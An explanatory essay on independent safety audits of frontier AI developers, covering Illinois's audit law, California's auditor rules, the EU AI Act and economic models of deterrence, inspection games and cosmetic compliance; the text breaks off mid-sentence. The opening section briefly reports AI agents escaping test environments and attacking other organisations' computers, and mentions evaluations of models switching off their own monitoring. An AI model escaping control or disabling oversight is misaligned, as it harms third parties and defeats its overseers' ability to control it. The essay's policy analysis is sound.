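# Safety audits of AI companies, and how a company that does not care about safety can make them useless

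## What is a safety audit, and what does the law require of AI companies?

A safety audit of an AI company is an independent check of whether the company controls the dangers of its most capable models as it claims to, or as a law requires. An auditor compares the company's conduct with a written standard and reports a conclusion to people who cannot check for themselves. Accountants have audited company finances this way since the nineteenth century, and outside inspectors also examine factories, cars, medical devices and buildings. The practice is new for AI. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law requiring large AI developers to undergo yearly audits, starting in 2028.

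The dangers are large. A model could give someone expert help with a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks that no human directs, or escape its developer's control. These dangers became less hypothetical during 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' computers.

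Laws on these dangers apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025 California required the largest of them to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Outsiders can read what the company promises, but they can't see whether engineers run the promised tests or whether managers hold back a release when a test goes badly. Legislators now want auditors to check this, but the company with the most to hide also has the most reason to make the audit useless.

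### Three parties and a standard

Any audit involves three parties. The auditee is the company being examined. The auditor examines it and signs a conclusion. The third party is the people who rely on that conclusion, such as a regulator deciding whether to investigate, a hospital deciding whether to buy, an insurer, an investor or a member of the public. A developer that hires specialists to look for weaknesses and keeps the findings to itself may get good advice, but this isn't an audit, because nobody outside the company can rely on the findings. Often the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays, so the people who depend on the auditor's honesty are not the auditor's customers.

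The auditor also needs a standard specific enough for a company to fail it. For example, an auditor can check the claim that no single employee can copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but can't check a statement like "We take security seriously."

Three other activities resemble audits, and press reports often mix them up. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might ask a model several hundred questions about dangerous viruses and compare its answers with those of trained virologists, or place it in a simulated office and watch whether it switches off its own monitoring. An evaluation measures a model, whereas an audit ends in a verdict about a company's claims or conduct. An auditor may rerun an evaluation, or may only check that the company ran the one it promised, recorded the score honestly and did what its framework requires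 for that score.

Unlike private auditors, government inspectors answer to the state, and the law usually lets them demand documents and punish refusal. A private auditor has only the access that a contract or statute provides, and can at most issue an unfavourable report or resign.

Certification is a decision to grant a mark or a permission, often based on an audit. The result is a yes or a no, and a company may need a yes before it can sell its product. An audit report can be long, with mixed findings, and even a damning report may not stop the company from selling.

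### Mistakes, lies and levels of assurance

Auditors are much better at finding mistakes than at finding lies, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a developer keeps 10,000 records of safety tests, and in 2 percent of them a technician skipped a step. An auditor who draws 150 records at random will find at least one bad record with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A sample of 150 records works well only if the bad records are still in the pile. If the company removes or rewrites the 200 bad records before the auditor arrives, the probability of finding one falls to zero, even if the auditor draws 1,500 records. To detect deception, an auditor needs evidence that the company did not prepare, which can come from an unannounced visit, a log the company cannot edit, or a private conversation with the technician.

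The textbook model of audit risk brings out a related problem. Accountants write the chance of wrongly giving a clean report as a product of three factors:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that something significant goes wrong. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. Multiplied together, they give the audit risk, which is the chance of a wrongly clean report. Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent and puts inherent risk at 0.8. The company has well-kept manuals and committee minutes, so the auditor puts control risk at only 0.25. The auditor can then tolerate a detection risk of 0.25, because 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05, and plans fairly light testing. But if the committee meets and keeps minutes that nobody acts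 on, control risk is really 1, and the chance of a wrongly clean report is 0.8 × 1 × 0.25, or 20 percent. Even if the auditor carried out the tests correctly, there were too few of them because the auditor trusted the manuals and minutes. The chance would be higher than 20 percent if someone were also hiding evidence from the tests.

Financial auditing standards require auditors to plan for fraud as well as error. The standards also state that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, because people who commit fraud try to hide it, for example by forging documents and coordinating their stories.

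How far a reader should trust an auditor's conclusion depends on the access and effort behind it. Auditors express this as an assurance level. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. To give it, an auditor tests the company's controls, gathers independent evidence and then states in positive form that the company complied with the standard in all material respects. Limited assurance takes much less work, mostly interviews and checks for inconsistencies. The auditor then states in negative form that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company did not comply. A hurried reader may think the two statements mean the same thing. A company with something to hide will want limited assurance because the auditor examines less and is therefore less likely to find problems.

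### The indifferent company

An indifferent company is a harder test of audit rules than a company that wants to learn about its own faults, for which most rules look adequate. The indifferent company does safety work only when skipping it would cost more. It wishes nobody harm and would rather not cause a disaster, but it gives no weight to harm to other people that doesn't lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost customer. It fixes a fault when the fix is cheap or the fault threatens sales, and it tells the auditor the truth when any other answer would cost more.

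Suppose an AI company's safety framework promises a month of testing before each release. If the company doesn't care about safety, it will look for a way to do less. It might test for two days and produce paperwork showing a month of testing, which is deception. Or it might revise the framework to promise "appropriate" testing, and then openly test for two days. This is paper compliance, which means meeting the wording of a requirement without achieving its purpose. The auditor can then honestly sign a clean report, because the company hasn't lied.

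Assuming that a company doesn't care about safety is a way to test rules, much as an engineer calculates how a bridge would behave under a load it may never carry. The assumption does not imply that any particular developer is indifferent. But a rule that works only on companies with good intentions adds little safety, so it helps to read the laws with an indifferent company in mind.

### Illinois: the first audit duty

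The law that goes furthest in the United States is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, points out that he did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

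The Act requires audits only of *large* frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model, which the Act defines as a broadly trained general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents.

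The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

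From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the precautions that follow, the protection of unreleased model weights, the use of outside parties to assess risks, and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The developer sets the thresholds and chooses the precautions.

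**When audits start.** The audit duty begins on the same day as the framework duty or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The deadline for publication runs from the day the developer receives the report.

**What the auditor examines.** The auditor checks the company's compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 covers the framework and the company's adherence to it, the transparency report due with each new model, the regular summaries of internal-use risks that the company sends to the state, and a ban on materially false statements. Other sections cover safety incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations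 under the whole Act, but the enacted wording is narrower. The Act therefore does not require an Illinois auditor to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

The auditor must state in the report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section, a phrase the Act does not define. The auditor must also explain any material deviations there, giving the rationale for each and any recommendations for improvement, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The report must also include the audit's method, the kinds of information reviewed, the personnel and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

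The auditor reports on whether the company did what Section 10 requires, and much of what it requires is that the company keep its own promises. The auditor does not have to conclude that the models are safe. The legislators also did not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. Accountants normally take "audit" to mean reasonable assurance, and the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants wrote those standards for other subjects. Cooley observes that an AI audit requires judgments about catastrophic risk and about whether precautions work in practice, and that most of the financial, privacy and cybersecurity audits companies already know do not require such judgments.

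**Who may audit.** The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the audit, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Illinois does not license AI auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

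The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It may also impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of papers. Such rules are reasonable when the papers describe how to steal a dangerous model. But a company that does not care about safety could use the same rules to hinder the audit, since an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare documents read on different days.

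The auditor delivers the report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Officials who ask for access to the report get it subject to the same redactions. The developer keeps the full version and must retain it for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected that officials might obtain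 one. Section 10 gives officials no right to demand the unredacted report, though a court case presumably would.

**What counts as a violation.** This is the part of the Act that matters most for an indifferent company, and summaries tend to pass over it. Section 25 lists the acts for which a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
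- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework;
- failing to have an independent audit performed as the Act requires;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

An auditor's conclusion that a developer has not substantially complied does not itself trigger a fine, and no clause stops the developer from releasing its next model. But a company that fails to follow its framework has committed a violation, and the audit report may be the best evidence of it. Cooley warns companies that the reports could be "roadmaps for regulators". The Attorney General still has to read the report, redactions included, decide to sue, and prove the violation.

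Lying to an auditor about how the company has implemented its framework also seems to be a violation, because the ban on false statements is not limited to public ones. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. It is less clear whether refusing an auditor access is a violation. A prosecutor could argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires, but no court has ruled on this yet.

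Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. Section 25 contains no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

Under the Illinois Act, the state agency must also designate any federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are substantially equivalent to the Act or stricter and that meet the Act's conditions, which include requiring independent audits. A developer may then declare that it will follow the designated federal rules instead of the Act's, and breaking those rules becomes a violation of the Act.

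### California: rules for auditors, none for being audited

California has twice come close to requiring audits. Senate Bill 1047 would have made the largest developers undergo yearly third-party audits. According to LegiPlex's record of the bill, it would also have entitled the Attorney General to the unredacted report, which is more than Illinois officials get. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The following year's bill, SB 53, originally required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement, and a California Assembly analysis lists the removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. As passed, SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. New York's comparable law, the RAISE Act, has no audit requirement either.

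On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating auditors. One of them, SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors whom the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency can withdraw that recognition for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or security lapses. A recognised organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates and on terms that do not depend on the outcome. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria do not amount to an endorsement of any AI system.

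SB 813 explicitly does not require companies to hire such an organisation, but it gives them an incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but does not decide it. A law-firm summary on Mondaq calls the meaning of this clause unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause mentions only that an audit was performed, not what it found. It does not prevent a plaintiff from using a bad report against the company, but a company that expects a good report gains evidence it can show a jury.

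From January 1, 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines the term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not seek a job with an organization while auditing it. They also may not accept an audit if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Mondaq's summary adds that they may not evaluate their own earlier work, must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and must describe the limitations of each audit in the report. Members of the public can report misconduct. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney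 General.

Nine days after signing the law, Newsom brought some of its deadlines forward by executive order. The criteria for verification organisations, due by January 2028 under the law, are now due by May 1, 2027. The registry will also open in 2027, but Mondaq's summary gives the opening date as May 1 in one place and December 1 in another.

The same order asked for proposals for stronger laws, which came in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies be required to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing an Anadolu Agency report, adds that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards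 into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could also revoke the licence of an auditor who lacks independence or expertise, whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, and officials would consider assigning auditors themselves instead of letting companies hire them.

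Together, these proposals would reverse several of the choices Illinois made, most importantly who writes the standard and who reads the full report. They are not binding unless the legislature passes them, and its members could not introduce new bills before December 7.

### Washington and Brussels

No federal law in the United States requires AI companies to undergo safety audits. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and developers do not have to comply with it unless Congress passes it. If Congress enacts an audit requirement, the Illinois provision on equivalent federal rules would become important.

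The federal government has a voluntary accord with six AI companies, which no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that signed and then hired a weak auditor, or none, would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The accord also seems, from the wording, to fall outside the Illinois provision on equivalent rules, because a voluntary accord does not *require* an audit.

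The European Union relies more on inspection. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Act itself does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. However, companies may sign a 2025 code of practice to help show that they comply, and those that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskier models. They may skip this if a model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and properly but found no suitable evaluator. These evaluations test the model and do not judge the company's conduct.

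The European Commission, through its AI Office, judges whether developers of general-purpose models comply with the law. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to demand documents and information from them. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties or, separately, for supplying misleading information or refusing access to the model. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million.

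Cooley compares the Illinois audit with two EU requirements. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits, and certain high-risk AI systems must pass conformity assessments. A conformity assessment is closer to certification than to an audit, because it determines whether a product may go on the market. Neither scheme audits how a frontier developer handles catastrophic risk.

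As of December 2026, no frontier developer in the United States is yet legally required to have its management of catastrophic risk audited. The table shows what exists and what is coming.

| Rule | Binding? | From when | Who picks the auditor | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Yes, on large frontier developers | Audits from January 1, 2028 | The developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; no fine for a bad audit result as such |
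| California SB 813 | No duty to be audited; state recognition of auditors is voluntary | Criteria due May 1, 2027 | Any company that wants an audit | The auditor can lose state recognition; a company that skips the audit pays nothing |
| California AB 1405 | Yes, on auditors | Ban on unregistered auditors from January 1, 2029 | Any company that wants an audit | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
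| California recommendations of November 2026 | No | Only if the legislature acts | Possibly the state | Nothing yet; auditors could lose their licences |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | No, a bill | Only if Congress enacts it | No rule in force | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | No, voluntary | Signed September 29, 2026 | No legal rule | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, but as evaluation and inspection, with no audit duty | Commission powers since August 2, 2026 | The Commission inspects or appoints experts; under the code of practice, the developer picks its evaluators | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

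## When does a company gain more by looking compliant than by being safe?

Real safety work takes engineers' time and computing power, and it may delay a release while a competitor's model goes on sale. Skipping it risks fines, lawsuits and lost customers. A company that does not care about safety skips the work if it expects to lose less that way, and then has to decide how much to spend on hiding the fact.

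### The deterrence calculation

The standard economic account of lawbreaking comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in another way. Offenders need no unusual motives in this account, only different costs and benefits. Becker writes the number of offences a person commits as

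O = O(p, f, u),

where p is the probability of conviction for each offence, f is the punishment, and u covers everything else, including the person's willingness to break the law. Offences fall when p or f rises.

An indifferent company has no reluctance to break the law, so only the money matters. It does the safety work only if

S < p(F + L).

Here S is the saving from skipping the work, p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the company, F is the fine, and L is the company's other losses when that happens, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

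A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and could save $40 million by skipping tests that its safety framework promises. If the auditor notices the missing tests half the time, the Attorney General sues in three-quarters of those cases, and the state wins four-fifths of its suits, then the probability that the company pays a penalty is p = 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.3. That may be too high, because several people have to act before the company pays anything.

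The highest Illinois penalty for a single repeat violation is $3 million, so at a 30% chance of paying it, the expected fine is $0.9 million. Safety pays only if the expected loss from the fine, lawsuits and lost customers is more than $40 million. At the same 30% chance, lawsuits and lost customers would have to cost the company more than about $130 million, which is over forty times the fine.

The EU's AI Act usually caps fines at 3 percent of turnover, which would be $1.5 billion here. With a fine that large, the company gains more by being safe even if L is zero, as long as p exceeds $40 million ÷ $1.5 billion, or about 2.7 percent.

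Both figures are maximum fines, and the actual fine may be much lower. If the European fine were a tenth of the maximum, p would have to exceed about 27 percent. But a prosecutor may count several violations. If Illinois charged each skipped test separately and won the maximum every time, the expected fine would pass $40 million at the 46th violation. No court has yet had to decide whether each skipped test counts as a separate violation.

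L is harder to estimate than F. Customers may leave after an accident that no regulator punishes, or stay after a fine because competing models are worse. Publicity also matters, but Illinois lets developers redact their own audit reports, so customers may learn little from them.

Fines should not necessarily grow with a company's size. *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman, 1981) describes the usual economic view that the expected punishment should equal the damage done, whoever the offender is. If skipping the tests adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a $1 billion accident, the expected damage is $50 million. Under this rule, with p at 0.3, the right fine would be about $167 million for both the invented developer and a company a tenth of its size. But Friedman shows that this rule is a special case of a more general one, which also counts the cost of preventing one more crime,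 and under which the right punishment may be higher or lower than the damage.

In Becker's model, a government could save money by auditing rarely and imposing very large fines if offenders care only about the average outcome. Only the probability of punishment (p) multiplied by the fine (f) then deters them, and catching people costs the state money while raising a fine costs almost nothing. But Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. There is also a limit to what a company can pay. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that the probability of punishment deters more than its size.

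### Paying to look safe

The calculation so far treats p as fixed, but a company can spend money to lower it. *Endogenous Inspectability* (Heyes, 1994) gives the example of a firm in a polluting industry that sets up "sanitised areas", clean parts of the plant that exist only for inspectors to see. An AI company could similarly keep a safety team that writes excellent reports but has no say over releases.

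This gives the company a third option. Assume L is $200 million, and spending $2 million on appearances cuts the chance of punishment from 30 percent to 5 percent. The table shows the average cost of each choice, in millions of dollars.

| What the company does | Cost with a $3 million fine | Cost with a $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safety work | 40 | 40 |
| Skips it and hides nothing | 0.3 × 203 = 60.9 | 0.3 × 1,700 = 510 |
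| Skips it and pays to look safe | 2 + 0.05 × 203 ≈ 12.2 | 2 + 0.05 × 1,700 = 87 |

With the small fine, the company would do the safety work if it couldn't fake it, but faking it costs less than a third as much, so the company does that instead. With the large fine, doing the work is the cheapest choice unless the company can get p below about 2.2 percent.

A larger fine also makes deception worth more. If L is zero and the fine is $3 million, perfect concealment saves the company only $0.9 million, so it will make little effort to deceive auditors. With a $1.5 billion fine, it would pay up to $40 million for perfect concealment, the amount it would otherwise spend on safety. Legislators who raise fines therefore also need auditors who are harder to fool.

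### The inspection game

Inspecting companies takes time and money, and inspectors respond to what companies do. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) argues that deterrence theory wrongly treats police behavior as fixed, like the chance of rain, when police react to what offenders do. He calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who acted as if he were alone until he found a footprint. His main example is speeding drivers and traffic police, but he also applies the argument to regulated industries.

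In the simplest version, a company gains g by violating a rule and loses F if an inspector catches it. The inspector loses k by inspecting and gains d from a catch, where d might be a bonus or a better reputation. An inspection always reveals any violation, F is larger than g, and d is larger than k.

| | The inspector inspects | The inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| The company violates | Company: g − F; inspector: d − k | Company: g; inspector: 0 |
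| The company complies | Company: 0; inspector: −k | Company: 0; inspector: 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always comes, the company complies. Inspections then waste money, so the inspector stops coming, the company starts breaking the rules, and the inspector comes back. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for both to choose at random, each with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

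Let q be the inspection rate and v the violation rate. By violating, the company gets g − qF on average, against zero for complying. The two are equal when

q = g/F.

An inspection brings the inspector vd − k on average, against zero for staying away. These are equal when

v = k/d.

The fine does not appear in the formula for v, the violation rate. If g is $40 million, F is $200 million, k is $1 million and d is $5 million, the inspector inspects 20 percent of the time and the company violates 20 percent of the time. Doubling the fine cuts the inspection rate to 10 percent but leaves the violation rate at 20 percent. The company might behave better for a while, but the inspector would then find less and come less often, until violating was as attractive as before. Tsebelis shows that rewards for good behaviour have the same effect, because the inspector inspects less in response to those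 too.

He concludes that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the inspector's payoffs. Halving k, perhaps by giving auditors direct access to test logs, would halve the violation rate. Raising d would also help, but when a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor may lose business by finding a violation. If d falls below k, the inspector never inspects and the company always violates.

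If deception means that an inspection reveals a violation only with probability a, the violation rate rises to k/(ad), because the inspector gains less on average from each inspection. A company that hides half its violations from a competent inspector doubles the violation rate, from 20 to 40 percent in the example.

Tsebelis's result doesn't apply when fines are very small. A company that saves $40 million by violating and risks only $3 million will violate every time, however often the inspector comes. Raising F + L above $40 million would change its behaviour. So the inspection game is not a reason to keep fines low, though it suggests that increases beyond that point may achieve less than legislators expect.

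### Inspectors who commit in advance

In Tsebelis's game, the inspector can always relax when violations become rare. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, point out that his result fails if the policy-maker moves first. They find that even when both sides move at once, it holds only for discrete choices and small changes in payoffs. A company can test for thirty days, twenty or two, so its choice isn't all-or-nothing.

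Game theorists call the first case inspector leadership, and *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) includes it in a survey of the field. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel, or another device with verifiable odds, to decide when to visit. Suppose the inspector in the example commits to a rate of 21 percent. The company would then lose $2 million on average by violating (40 − 0.21 × 200), so it complies every time. If the fine doubles, a rate of 11 percent is enough to keep violations at zero, so the inspector can visit about half as often.

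A commitment to inspect is hard to keep, because the inspector keeps paying for visits that find nothing. A statute can help, as in Illinois, which requires an audit every year, whatever the last one found. But the commitment also has to cover how much testing is done, which the Act doesn't specify. Otherwise, an auditor who expects a clean result can send two junior staff for a week.

In von Stengel's model, an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the inspected party can count them. If the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the inspected party obeys the law while visits remain and breaks it once they have run out. Similarly, if a contract allows an auditor two surprise visits a year and both have happened by June, the company can stop complying until January without risking another. Auditors can prevent this by always keeping some chance of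 another visit.

An inspector who commits to a level of effort in advance can't adjust it to match the violations that actually occur. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) finds that whether committing is in the enforcer's interest depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines the puzzle using evolutionary game theory.

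People in a laboratory don't behave quite as Tsebelis's equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, ran the game with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. In each of 30 rounds, players could steal from one another, and inspectors decided whether to pay for an inspection. A thief gained 5 points and, if caught, paid a fine of 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the higher fine should have left thefts at 50 percent and cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent. Instead, both fell, and the statistical results suggest that the fine affected thefts more than inspections.

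Rauhut and Junker conclude from a laboratory experiment that punishment deters people because they do not reason as far ahead as the theory assumes. A large company with lawyers and a compliance budget may reason further ahead than a laboratory volunteer, so the experiment is only modest evidence about AI developers. Studies of real crime have produced conflicting results on whether harsher punishment deters it.

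### Safety departments for show

Sociologists describe how a company can end up with a safety department that changes nothing without anyone deciding to cheat, whereas game theorists assume that someone does. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders expect to see them. An organisation that has them looks legitimate and keeps its funding and support. When the official procedures would get in the way of daily work, staff work in ways that differ from them (sociologists call this decoupling), and managers avoid the close inspection that would expose the difference.

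Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which showed attention to the law whether or not hiring changed. In later work Edelman argued that courts came to accept these as signs of compliance, so employers helped decide what the law meant. AI developers could shape the meaning of safety law in the same way, because Illinois leaves the details of safety frameworks to them, and auditors will probably judge later frameworks by what the first large developers wrote.

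American law in many fields reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argues that the outward signs of such a programme are easy to copy, and that courts struggle to tell whether it works, especially after the event. Federal sentencing guidelines make this harder still, because a programme's failure to prevent an offence doesn't by itself prove it ineffective. A company can therefore buy a code of conduct, a training course and a hotline, continue the profitable misconduct, and face a smaller penalty if it is caught.

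In the deterrence formula, a cosmetic programme like this can lower both p and F. California's SB 813 raises a similar worry because it makes the fact that an audit "has been performed" relevant in a lawsuit. Krawiec's 2003 review of the evidence found little sign that internal compliance programmes reduced misconduct. Legislators should therefore be cautious about rewarding companies merely for having a programme, though the review doesn't show that every programme fails.

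She also notes that managers may collect the benefits of misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses. If an executive's bonus depends on releasing a model by June, a possible fine three years later may not matter much to that executive, even if S < p(F + L) for the company as a whole.

Auditors can add to the problem. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's control systems instead of the work those systems control, because the systems leave tidy records and are easier to audit. Organisations then design their systems to produce the records, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures everyone involved. Power interprets a wide range of audits but doesn't measure how often they fail, so his book doesn't show how common the ritual is. But the risk he describes applies to the Illinois audit, because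 it includes a detailed assessment of internal controls.

AI companies have already used test results in this way. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Critics also objected to how the company had collected people's photographs, which the accuracy claim did not address.

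### Mixed motives

Few real companies are as single-minded as one that does not care about safety at all. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that companies, and the people in them, care about profit but also about obeying the law and doing right. A regulator who assumes every company is dishonest may destroy the goodwill of those that would have cooperated. They proposed an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts at the bottom with advice and persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the company doesn't respond, and at the top can take away its licence. Most cases should end near the bottom, partly because companies know they could lose their licences.

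Krawiec, who criticises this kind of cooperative regulation, accepts that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, distinguish a "logic of consequences", in which people weigh costs and benefits, from a "logic of appropriateness", in which they do what they think someone in their position should do. They expect combining the two to improve compliance. Some companies break rules without weighing costs and benefits. A paper published by the OECD (1993) lists failing to understand a rule and losing belief in it among the sources of non-compliance. If a company has misunderstood its duties, an auditor who explains them may help a lot, while a bigger fine does little.

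Many firms seem to obey environmental, tax and safety rules more than the deterrence formula predicts, given that audits are rare and fines low (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006). Conscience may explain this, but the economist Winston Harrington proposed a selfish explanation in 1988. Suppose a regulator keeps two groups of firms and inspects one more often, with heavier fines. A firm that gets caught moves to the strict group and can return by behaving well. Even an indifferent firm may then comply when the immediate fine is small, because it wants to escape the strict group or stay out of it. A good compliance record is therefore weak evidence of good motives. When Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model in a laboratory, people responded to the incentives less sharply than it predicts.

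Studies inside organisations more firmly support the idea that staff are divided. The sociologist Susan Silbey and a co-author observed safety practices at several sites and found that people saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their relationship with the regulator was. An AI company's safety researchers might welcome an auditor who backs their request for another month of testing, while the managers responsible for the release date might dread the visit. These divisions help the auditor, because employees who disagree with management may say what the documents leave out.

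A company can employ many conscientious people and still behave like an indifferent one if none of them can delay a release. The enforcement pyramid is weak against such a company because the regulator moves from persuasion to penalties only after noticing that persuasion has failed, and a company that is good at looking compliant shows no sign of that failure. In Illinois, the regulator also has little room to escalate, because the Act allows nothing harsher than fines.

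## What happens when the company chooses and pays its auditor?

The Illinois Act prohibits an AI company from offering its auditor a bonus for a clean report. But the auditor still has a financial reason to write one, because it knows that an unhappy client can hire a different auditor the next year.

### How audits go soft without a bribe

An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it plainly or tone it down. Reporting it plainly puts future income at risk. Let m be the auditor's yearly profit from the client, n the number of years the client would otherwise stay, and r the extra chance of losing the client after a critical report. Honesty then costs the auditor about rmn. Toning the problem down costs cD on average, where c is the chance that the truth comes out and D is what the auditor would then lose through lawsuits, penalties and departing clients. An auditor who cares only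 about money is honest if

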